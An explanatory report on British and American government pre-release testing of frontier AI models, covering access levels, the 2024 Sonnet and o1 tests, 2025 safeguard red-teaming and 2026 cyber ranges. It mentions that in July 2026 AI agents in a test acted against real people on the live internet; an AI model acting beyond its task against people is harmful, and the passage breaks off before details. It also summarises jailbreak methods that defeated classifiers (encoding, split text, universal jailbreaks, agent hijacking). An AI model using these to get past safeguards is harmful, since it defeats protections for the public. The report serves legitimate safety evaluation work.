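# Pre-deployment access to frontier AI models for foreign government evaluators

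## What foreign testing before release is and who must agree to it

Pre-deployment access is permission to test an AI model before its developer releases it. The British government has tested American frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) before release since 2024, and still does at the end of 2026. The testers work for the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it depends on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British until American agencies had reviewed them. Seventeen days after first reporting the request, the press reported that Washington had dropped it.

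It is hard to tell how much access Britain lost in between. The institute did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, but ministers never confirmed a wider loss, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

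Companies based in the United States and China build most of the leading models, outside the reach of British law, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Most governments are in Britain's position or a weaker one. A government elsewhere that wants to examine such a model before release must do so as a foreign evaluator, meaning a government body that tests a model built in another country, and it needs permission from someone abroad.

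### What an evaluator does with an unreleased model

The AI Security Institute described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its capability tests measure whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, break into a computer system, or carry out a long series of actions with little human oversight. Other tests measure safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to stop the model from giving dangerous help.

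The cheapest capability tests are sets of questions. A second AI model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by experts, and the testers check its grades against human ones. In agent tests, which are closer to real use, the testers give the model software tools and a task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Specialists also probe the model by hand, a practice known as red teaming. The slowest method is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. The testers choose harmless tasks from which they can still learn something about dangerous ones.

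When a model fails a test, it may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. Better prompts, extra tools or some further training can turn a failure into a success, and the institute said it was a long way from claiming that its methods drew out the most a determined user could get. This uncertainty is the main reason evaluators ask for more access to a model than a customer has.

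In safeguard tests, the testers assume that the model has dangerous knowledge and try to extract it despite the defences. These results need to be read alongside those of capability tests, because a filter that testers can bypass in an afternoon matters a great deal if the model can help with a pathogen, and rather little if it can't.

A developer who learns of a flaw before release can still fix it, retrain the model, or delay the launch. After release, the developer has fewer options. A company that runs the model on its own servers can still change the filters, but people will have been using the model in the meantime. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, cannot recall the copies.

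So the testers need time, and developers are usually in a hurry. The institute planned its work in tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- If those turn up something worrying, the testers add manual probing and some red teaming, which takes one to two weeks.
- A large jump in capability calls for full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks.

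To save days, the institute writes and reviews its experiments and drafts its report before it gets the model. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier version that resembles the final one, though nobody has settled how similar the two must be.

These tests do not certify that a model is safe, because the institute thought the science was not mature enough for that. A bad result also does not oblige anyone to act. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the public testers and the company disagree about a risk.

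Besides helping to fix a new model, early access gives a government a chance to learn what the model can break into and repair its own systems first. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays Politico's reporting, says a senior American official gave roughly this reason for wanting US agencies to go before the British. So two friendly governments can both want a model tested but disagree over who tests it first.

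### Levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from a chat window to a copy of the model. The levels below are ordered from least to most revealing, but a developer can mix them, so a tester may well have a later level without all the earlier ones.

With ordinary queries, the tester types questions and reads answers as a customer would, but before release. The tester learns what the public will be able to do with the model and how well the safeguards hold against someone with no special privileges, but little about how the model works. The developer still reveals the existence and quality of an unannounced product, so the institute uses code names for each main company and each test. A foreign government could also use the model for its own purposes during the weeks of early access, including for hacking if the model is good at it.

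The developer can next switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. The model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but if it answers one, nothing blocks the answer. The tester can run the same attacks with the filters on and off to work out how much protection comes from the filters and how much from the model itself. However, dangerous answers now leave the developer's system, and the tester's account becomes worth stealing.

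A helpful-only model has not been trained to refuse requests. Refusals make capability harder to measure, because a model that declines to explain a synthesis route looks much like one that doesn't know it. Without them, testers can get far closer to the model's real limit. But such a model will help anyone with anything, so both the developer and the tester have to guard it carefully. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, said in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed.

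The next kinds of access are to the model's visible reasoning and the details of its safeguards. Many current models write out intermediate working before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary of it. The full text can help a tester see whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because it held back, and whether it had worked out that it was in a test, though the text is not a perfectly reliable record of how the model reached its answer. A rival could use the same text to train a competing model. Details of the safeguards, such as what the filters look for and what the company's own tests found, save the tester weeks of guessing but would also help an attacker. The institute asked for regular technical discussions with developers on these matters.

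Fine-tuning means further training on examples that the tester chooses. The tester usually sends the examples to the developer, which runs the training on its own machines, so the weights stay with the developer. The tester learns what a capable adversary could get the model to do with some effort, and whether the safeguards survive the retraining. The retrained model may be more dangerous than the original.

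The last kind of access is to the weights themselves. A tester who holds them can run the model on its own computers for as long as it likes, retrain it without limits, and study the computations inside it, without the developer watching. It can also copy the model, and the developer cannot verify afterwards that every copy is gone. The institute's list of what evaluators need did not include the weights. Testers don't need permission to use an open-weight model. For closed models, engineers are working on methods that would let an outsider test the weights without being able to take them.

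Testing also exposes the tester's questions to the developer. Questions about weapons may draw on secret knowledge, and a developer that logged them could train its next model to pass the tests. The institute therefore wanted guarantees that companies would not record its tests, and did not want to reveal its full methods even to companies it trusted.

### Three arrangements of consent

In the simplest arrangement, the developer alone decides whether to grant access. It weighs the benefits of free expert testing and goodwill from a foreign government against the work involved and the risk of leaks. The American companies whose models Britain tested under the 2024 agreements made this decision themselves. Their own government did not object, and it took part.

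The developer may instead decide while its government can object. The objection can be a binding order or a request, and a company that depends on its government's goodwill may treat the two similarly. President Trump's fairly mild executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to draw up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the US government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and it ruled out any mandatory licence, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Even so, a delay can have much the same effect as a refusal. If American agencies use the full 30 days and the company wants to launch soon afterwards, a foreign tester that needs several weeks for its deepest tests won't finish them before release.

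This arrangement also makes it hard to tell why a company refused access. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos 5.1 because the model was available only to a set of US organizations, but that does not establish to what extent the restriction was the company's own choice. OpenAI let British evaluators test GPT-6 Astra before release during the same period.

In the remaining arrangement, the government decides whether to allow testing because it owns or directs the developer. The company's commercial reasons for agreeing matter only as far as the government shares them. A foreign evaluator has to persuade the government, which will also consider secrecy, military advantage and what it could ask for in exchange.

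For foreign testing, a nationalized developer is one that a government owns or directs closely enough to decide who sees its models. This is broader than the usual meaning, state ownership, because a private company under close enough orders has no more say over access than a state-owned one. A practical test is whether the government can bring in foreign evaluators against the company's wishes, not just keep them out. A private laboratory whose state contract gives officials control of access would count, but a company in which the state holds a passive minority stake would not.

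The closest the US has come to nationalizing AI so far is the Commerce Department's June 2026 decision to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes. Barring foreigners from access was a very strong objection, but it doesn't meet the definition of nationalization because the government did not take over the choice of who could test the models.

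### The British and American institutes

The British government founded UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It is a research body, not a regulator, inside the government department responsible for science, and it says it has over 100 technical staff. The companies give it access to their models under voluntary agreements, and the Commons committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of ten gaps in British AI law.

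The British institute's American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI. Like the British institute, it works through voluntary agreements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists among its duties guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is in some tension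 with its role as Britain's testing partner. It has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head, and White House officials recently asked its staff to report to them informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The British institute's budget is about eight times as large by the AP's count and almost six times as large by Transformer's.

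### Three questions for each case

The Commerce Department formally blocked Mythos and Fable, but Transformer traced the decision to a struggle among people close to the president. The government's own model testers had little part in it.

Pre-deployment access can mean a week of ordinary queries or a month with a helpful-only model, and the two support very different conclusions about whether a model is dangerous.

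American companies have received useful findings from the British in return for access. The safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic for Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the American centre found. A government that controlled its own developer would receive the same findings, but it might want something different in return, such as access to the other country's secrets.

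## The first joint US and UK tests, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024

In late 2024, after a year of fairly vague promises, the British and American institutes published the results of their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

### The promises, November 2023 to August 2024

The first promise of testing came on 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. Ten countries and the European Union agreed a short statement with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China attended the summit but did not join the statement.

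The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is cautiously worded. The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test new models for risks to national security and society, before and after release. Governments "plan" to build up their own testing staff and to share results with countries where a model will be on sale, if they can do so safely. No company committed to handing over a model, and the statement has no deadline, procedure or penalty.

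It also gives the leading role to the developer's home government. Each government is to ensure that outsiders evaluate the frontier models "developed within their countries", working with like-minded governments "as appropriate". A country that only uses a model remains responsible for protecting its own citizens but gains no claim to test the model first. This gave Britain a weak basis for asking to test American models.

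The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made the agreement sound much firmer. In the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would test new models together before release. UKTN (2023), a technology news site, noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was binding. The Labour Party, then in opposition, promised to legally require companies to submit new models for independent tests. Labour won the election of July 2024, but Britain still has no such law. Even in the UK Government's own press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, doubted that voluntary commitments would mean much without more accountability.

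By spring 2024 the doubts looked justified. According to a newsletter by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the British institute before release. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

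UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, gave a more positive account. It mentions tests of one frontier model before its release and "real engagement" from the leading companies, but doesn't name the model or its developer. One company sharing one model would be consistent with both accounts. But the true number may have been higher, because an institute that keeps quiet about unreleased products can't easily rebut a story like Politico's.

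The institute was also very new. When its chair arrived in June 2023, the science department employed one AI researcher, and by May 2024 the institute had just over 30 technical staff. In the meantime, it practised on publicly available models and released Inspect, its evaluation software, for free.

On 1 April 2024 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two countries' AI safety institutes. Donelan's statement to MPs, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024), lists joint activities in which the two sides "intend to engage", starting with a shared approach to evaluating models. The two sides planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, according to Faegre Drinker's *UK and US Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024). The US Department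 of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* also lists planned exchanges of staff and information.

UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* also includes an agreement to "share model access". This could have mattered a lot to a foreign evaluator, but the memorandum recorded only what the two governments hoped to do. No company signed it, and neither institute could pass on access that a company had not granted.

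In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These were also voluntary memoranda of understanding, so a company that backed out would have annoyed the Commerce Department but broken no law. The main benefit for the British was political. The US government was now testing the same models and had agreed to work with the UK, so American companies had little reason to fear that it would object to British testing.

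### How the institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet

US AISI and UK AISI tested a pre-release version of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas: biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024. In their technical report, published on 19 November, the institutes describe the length of their access only as "a limited period" before release.

The US testers also had a helpful-only version of Sonnet. In the safeguards tests, they used it to grade the ordinary Sonnet's thousands of answers to harmful requests, because an ordinary model might have refused to grade them. The report does not describe using the helpful-only version to measure dangerous capabilities, which is the usual purpose of such a version.

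The testers first ran the model on practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in their set-up that made the model seem weaker than it was. They adjusted the prompts and the software before running the full tests.

In most of the tests the model worked as an agent, in a simple loop:

1. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools, and a record of everything the model has done so far.
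2. The model writes out some reasoning and proposes an action.
3. The software runs the action as a command inside a sealed-off Linux environment, adds the result to the record, and goes back to the first step.

The loop ended when the model submitted an answer or ran out of turns. The model's tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. For hacking tasks, the testers added Ghidra, a program from the US National Security Agency (NSA) for reverse engineering compiled software.

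In the hacking tests, the model had ten tries at each task, and the headline score is the share of tasks it solved at least once. This is a sensible measure for hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't. In the American software tests, the model had five tries, and the testers averaged the scores.

The institutes compared the model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, all of which were already on sale. If a new model is no better at hacking than one people have been using for months, its release probably adds little risk. The testers had tuned their agent software mainly for the two Sonnets, so the comparison favoured them. They considered this the cautious choice because they were trying not to miss a jump in dangerous ability.

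### What they found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet

These are the main capability scores that US AISI and UK AISI published for hacking and software. Developers have long since replaced the models tested.

| Tester | Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 40 public hacking challenges, ten tries each | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK | 29 hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level, ten tries each | 90% | 82% |
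| UK | 14 hacking tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, ten tries each | 36% | 29% |
| US | Nine tasks in improving an AI model (0% = no improvement, 100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% |
| UK | Software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% |
| UK | General reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% |

The upgraded Sonnet performed at the level of a capable beginner in hacking. The British experts rated each task by the skill a person would need to solve it. The model solved most tasks at the level of a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer with no security training, and about a third at the level of an apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience. Every model failed the three tasks at the level of an experienced practitioner or above.

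The American challenges came from Cybench, a public collection of challenges from professional hacking competitions, whose organisers had recorded how long the first human team took to solve each one. None of the models solved any of the 16 challenges that took the fastest team more than 75 minutes. The model had up to 100 turns per attempt, but halving that number would have lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point, so more turns alone would probably not have helped it much.

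The UK testers also worked through some of the failures by hand to find out how much help the model would have needed. In one task with three security flaws, the model reliably found two but could not exploit the third, even with hints. In another, the testers gave it the right strategy and a skeleton of the code, and it still failed to write a working attack. In a third, it drew up a correct plan but couldn't carry it out. I think these cases are more informative than the percentages because they show that the model often found roughly the right approach but lacked the skill to finish.

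The lead of 57% over 48% that the table shows for the American software tests was not statistically significant, and neither were most of the differences on individual tasks. In the British tests, the upgraded model's advantage was largest in general reasoning, such as finding information and working out whether a business activity makes money. It succeeded only 5% of the time on the few machine-learning tasks that take a human expert an hour or more, though the older models scored zero.

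For biology, the US testers used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work, with scores from PhD-level scientists for comparison. The upgraded Sonnet did much worse than the scientists at planning cloning experiments, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, but roughly matched them at reading tables. It did slightly better than they did on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when the testers gave it Python with standard biology packages. These tools made no clear difference to its cloning answers. None of the questions dealt with biological weapons, so the results are only indirect evidence about that risk.

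The safeguards did poorly. UK evaluators reused an attack prompt they had written for the previous Sonnet, without changing it. The new model complied with 78% of a public set of harmful requests on the first try, and with 98% within five tries. The prompt barely reduced the model's competence, with its score on a set of difficult science questions going from 60.6% to 60.1%. A second attack, aimed at agents, raised compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%. The new model resisted one public attack better than its predecessor, complying with 19% of requests within 20 tries instead of 53%.

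The US institute tried four attacks and had the grader score each answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). Without an attack, 98% of answers scored 1, but under each attack at least half scored 4 or 5. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and both institutes added that the same was true of other companies' models.

The finding was not especially alarming for hacking, because someone who got past the safeguards would have gained an assistant with a beginner's skills. It is harder to judge how serious the finding was for biology, because the UK evaluators did not publish their results in that area.

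### The test of o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their report on 18 December. Their test of o1 was narrower than their test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering hacking, biology and software development but not safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They may have left out safeguards because the version they received lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public one.

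The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, which make up most of an agent's work. The testers rewrote their prompts, added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and reran the full tests. They warned that a version better adapted to using tools might score higher. They compared o1 with the same models as before, plus the upgraded Sonnet.

| Tester | Test | o1 | Best older model |
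|---|---|---|---|
| US | 40 public hacking challenges, ten tries each | 45% | 35% |
| UK | Hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level, ten tries each | 79% | 90% |
| UK | Hacking tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, ten tries each | 36% | 46% |
| US | Tasks in improving an AI model, average of ten tries | 48% | 49% |
| UK | Software engineering tasks | 50% | 67% |
| UK | General reasoning tasks | 57% | 58% |

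NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes o1 as roughly on a par with the older models, except in cryptography. In the US hacking test, o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. It also kept finding solutions late in its allowance of turns, after the other models had mostly stopped making progress.

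The British scores depend on very few tasks. The report's summary gives o1 46% at the apprentice level, while its detailed results and NIST's overview both give 36%. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% at this level in the first report and 46% in the second, although it was nominally the same model. With 13 or 14 tasks, one extra success raises the score by seven or eight points, so neither o1's lower score nor Sonnet's apparent improvement is strong evidence of a difference in ability.

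The tool faults may also have held o1 back. In one group of British tasks, the agent has to work with tools that may contain bugs. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts at these tasks, while o1-preview, the version OpenAI had released in September, succeeded in 73%. OpenAI is unlikely to have made the model that much worse at reasoning in three months. A problem with how the early version of o1 used tools is the likelier explanation, though the institutes did not establish the cause.

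In biology, o1 matched the human experts on questions about tables and fell short elsewhere, although Python tools brought it close to them on DNA and protein sequences. When the US testers asked each cloning question 20 times and took the most common answer, o1 reached the experts' level, which suggests that a single attempt can understate what a model can do. Its scores generally fell when the testers removed the multiple-choice options from some of the sequence questions, partly because its numerical answers were often off by one. This suggests that a multiple-choice test can overstate a model's ability.

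### How far the tests were joint

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the work "separate but complementary tests". The US and UK institutes each ran their own tests on their own tasks, and they helped each other with methods and interpreting the results. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reasonably puts "joint" in quotation marks and describes the testing as parallel.

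The two institutes shared many of their tools. Both used the same basic agent loop and chose from the same comparison models, and the US institute ran its hacking and software tests on Inspect, which is British software. The UK institute also supplied two of the four attacks that the US institute used on Sonnet, one a private prompt and the other a public prompt that it had modified. Sharing these was a sign of trust, because a working attack is more sensitive than a test score.

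Each institute also had help from other parts of its government. The Home Office helped the UK institute write its private set of criminal requests. For o1, specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the US institute's hacking tests, and staff from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

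The cooperation is hardest to assess in biology. Both reports state that the UK institute was "not publishing" its biology findings "at this time", without giving a reason. The two institutes may have compared their results in private, but outsiders have only the US results, which come from tests using public questions about ordinary laboratory work.

Running separate tests had a clear benefit, because the two sets of results together showed that neither ranking was very reliable. The US tests ranked o1 as better at hacking than any other model the US had tested, but the UK tests ranked it behind Sonnet. Some of the disagreement is noise, and some comes from the difference between competition puzzles and the UK tasks.

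Both institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial results before release, and published their reports four weeks after Sonnet's launch and 13 days after o1's. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in o1's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, but left out the results.

### Tests that could not stop a release

The institutes acknowledged that their access was short and their resources were limited. They expected ordinary users to find better ways to draw out the models' abilities and, in Sonnet's case, to bypass its safeguards. They had spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user with more money might have got better results. The UK institute tried only one design of hacking agent and said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign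 that a model is "safe or appropriate for release".

At the time of Bletchley, Labour and Marles had objected that a voluntary test has no force if the results are bad. The British government had already answered part of this objection when it set up the institute. In a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, it said the institute would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The institute's evaluations were meant to help companies and governments make better-informed decisions and to give early warning of the most serious risks.

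This is a reasonable answer for the models of 2024. A government that blocked Sonnet for its weak safeguards would have had to explain why equally vulnerable competitors could stay on sale, and the tests were also too rough to support a ban. The answer gets weaker as models become more dangerous, because ignoring a warning could then do more harm.

It also depends on developers using what they learn, and the two reports contain little evidence about whether they did. Anthropic received the initial findings and released Sonnet. Neither report mentions a fix or delay resulting from the tests, although developers recorded fixes after some later British tests.

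## British tests with deeper access, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 UK AISI and its American counterpart, by then renamed CAISI, attacked safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic were still building. The companies showed the testers a lot that customers never see, and fixed weaknesses the testers found. In 2026 UK AISI also ran models against simulated company networks with the models' safeguards switched off. One of these tests went wrong in July, when AI agents took action against real people on the live internet.

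### The safeguard work of 2025

UK AISI started testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025. It continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, in July and of GPT-5 in August. Some of the work therefore came before each release and some after. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the British testers received:

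- prototypes of safeguards that the public had not seen
- helpful-only versions of the models
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of its monitors, which are separate AI models that check conversations for dangerous content
- tests with chosen protections switched off, including the system that bans abusive accounts

Testers can use the monitors' reasoning to see why one request got through and another did not, and then improve their next attempt. The account bans had to be removed because developing an attack triggers many alerts, and testers make slow progress if they keep losing their accounts.

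The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get past the safeguards for almost any harmful request, so an attacker can reuse one at every step of a long project. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would attack again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test versions in response to the institute's findings.

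UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI addressed some by changing the product, others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and others by further training its classifiers (the filters that look for dangerous content). Some weaknesses in how OpenAI had put the product together let dangerous material go in or out without triggering any filter. Testing the filters one by one would probably have missed these, because even a filter that works perfectly can't catch material that never reaches it.

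OpenAI did not say how long it took to fix the problems the British testers found. It gave a time only for two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which it fixed within one business day. CAISI had combined ordinary software flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was operating and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so the fix came after the launch.

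Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its Claude models. The testers attacked them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and continued testing afterwards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes much the same access as OpenAI gave, including completely unprotected models and internal documents on known weaknesses. Customers learn only that a filter has blocked a request, but the testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether a change to an attack brought it closer to getting through.

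Anthropic listed five kinds of finding:

- misleading text that made the classifiers let harmful material pass
- requests disguised with codes and substituted characters
- harmful text broken into harmless-looking pieces
- a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the usual detection methods
- an automated system that turned weak attacks into strong ones

Anthropic patched the first kind and improved its detection of the next two. It restructured its safeguards in response to the universal jailbreak, because blocking that one attack would have left similar ones open. It was still working on the results of the automated system when it published. It did not say how many weaknesses were found in total or how long repairs took, and it did not separate the British findings from the American ones.

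Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which had an interest in looking safe and cooperative. The two governments confirmed its broad outline. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI thanked both companies for in-depth access, including to non-public tools and safeguard details, and NIST said the joint work led to concrete security improvements.

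The British science department (DSIT) announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. This does not show how much of the improvement was due to the British. OpenAI alone reported more than 5,000 hours of testing of its biological safeguards across three campaigns, with several outside partners. AISI's testers still got past every system in the end, and in February 2026 the institute published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended models.

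OpenAI pointed out that some of the flaws would have been much harder for real attackers to find, because they cannot see the monitors' reasoning and are not protected from bans. By the end of the 2025 work, anyone developing a universal attack on OpenAI's full set of safeguards would have triggered so many warnings that the company would probably have banned them before they finished. Some of the British findings were therefore less urgent than they sound. Even so, a company would much rather learn of such a flaw from a tester than after an attacker has found it.

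The work took up the companies' engineering time and gave a foreign government some of their most sensitive information. The institute had both a description of the safeguards and working ways around them, a combination that would be very useful to a thief. In return, the companies learned of some weaknesses before launch. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from British pre-release testing in 2026.

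### Simulated break-ins in 2026

The institute's hacking tests of 2024 were mostly short, separate puzzles. By 2026 it was also using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. In its early ranges, experts arranged the weaknesses in a chain, so each successful step opened the way to the next. AISI acknowledged that these ranges had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

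One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to a summary on daily.dev, a site that collects technology articles. The model also solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" tasks. Eighteen months earlier, every model in the joint tests had failed the few British tasks at the level of an experienced practitioner or above.

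In May the institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. Mythos Preview also solved "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

By then the institute was running out of hard tests. It tracks progress by how long a task models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). They succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the suite, even though the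 institute limited how much text they could process on each one.

So the institute spent five months building a much harder range, "Zero Energy". The institute expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The security company SpecterOps helped design the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review it.

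Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separately administered networks for general business, IT management and research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists defences including automated protection on individual machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a dedicated computer for administrators. The model starts on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no login. It must obtain the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which an attacker can use much like the password itself. The builders did not plant a route to it, and the model receives only the goal.

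The institute published its results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that a model will always succeed, but would be unlikely if its true success rate were much below 80%.

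Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier ranges. I think it matters more than the success rate, because real networks contain no planted clues, so a model that can only follow such clues is far less useful against them.

The institute gave several reasons why the test was easier than a real attack. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and one standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. No security team was watching the network or responding to alarms. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real organisations' networks. The most serious problem was a mistake in a router's settings, which let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected systems without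 first breaking into the outer ones.

Other limits of the test may have made the models look weaker than they are. The institute treated the results as a minimum because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the results did not prove that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He added, Infosecurity Magazine reported, that they did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Many of those networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

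The results supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report from cursdeguvernare.ro. Outside confirmation is valuable because companies can have commercial reasons to exaggerate their models' abilities, as well as safety reasons to be cautious. The NCSC used the findings to urge British organisations to fix known flaws within hours and disconnect systems that don't need the internet.

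Not all of these tests clearly took place before release. According to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale about two weeks before the results appeared. GPT-6 Astra had been out since September, and it is unclear from press accounts of Zero Energy whether its runs came before or after that launch, although the British did test the model in other ways before release. Mythos Preview is hard to classify because Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations, so the April results came before any general release but not necessarily before the first customers had it.

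### The incident of July 2026

In late July 2026 the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs in total. As usual in its range tests, it had given the models live internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which were on in every version customers could buy, to see what the models could do at their best.

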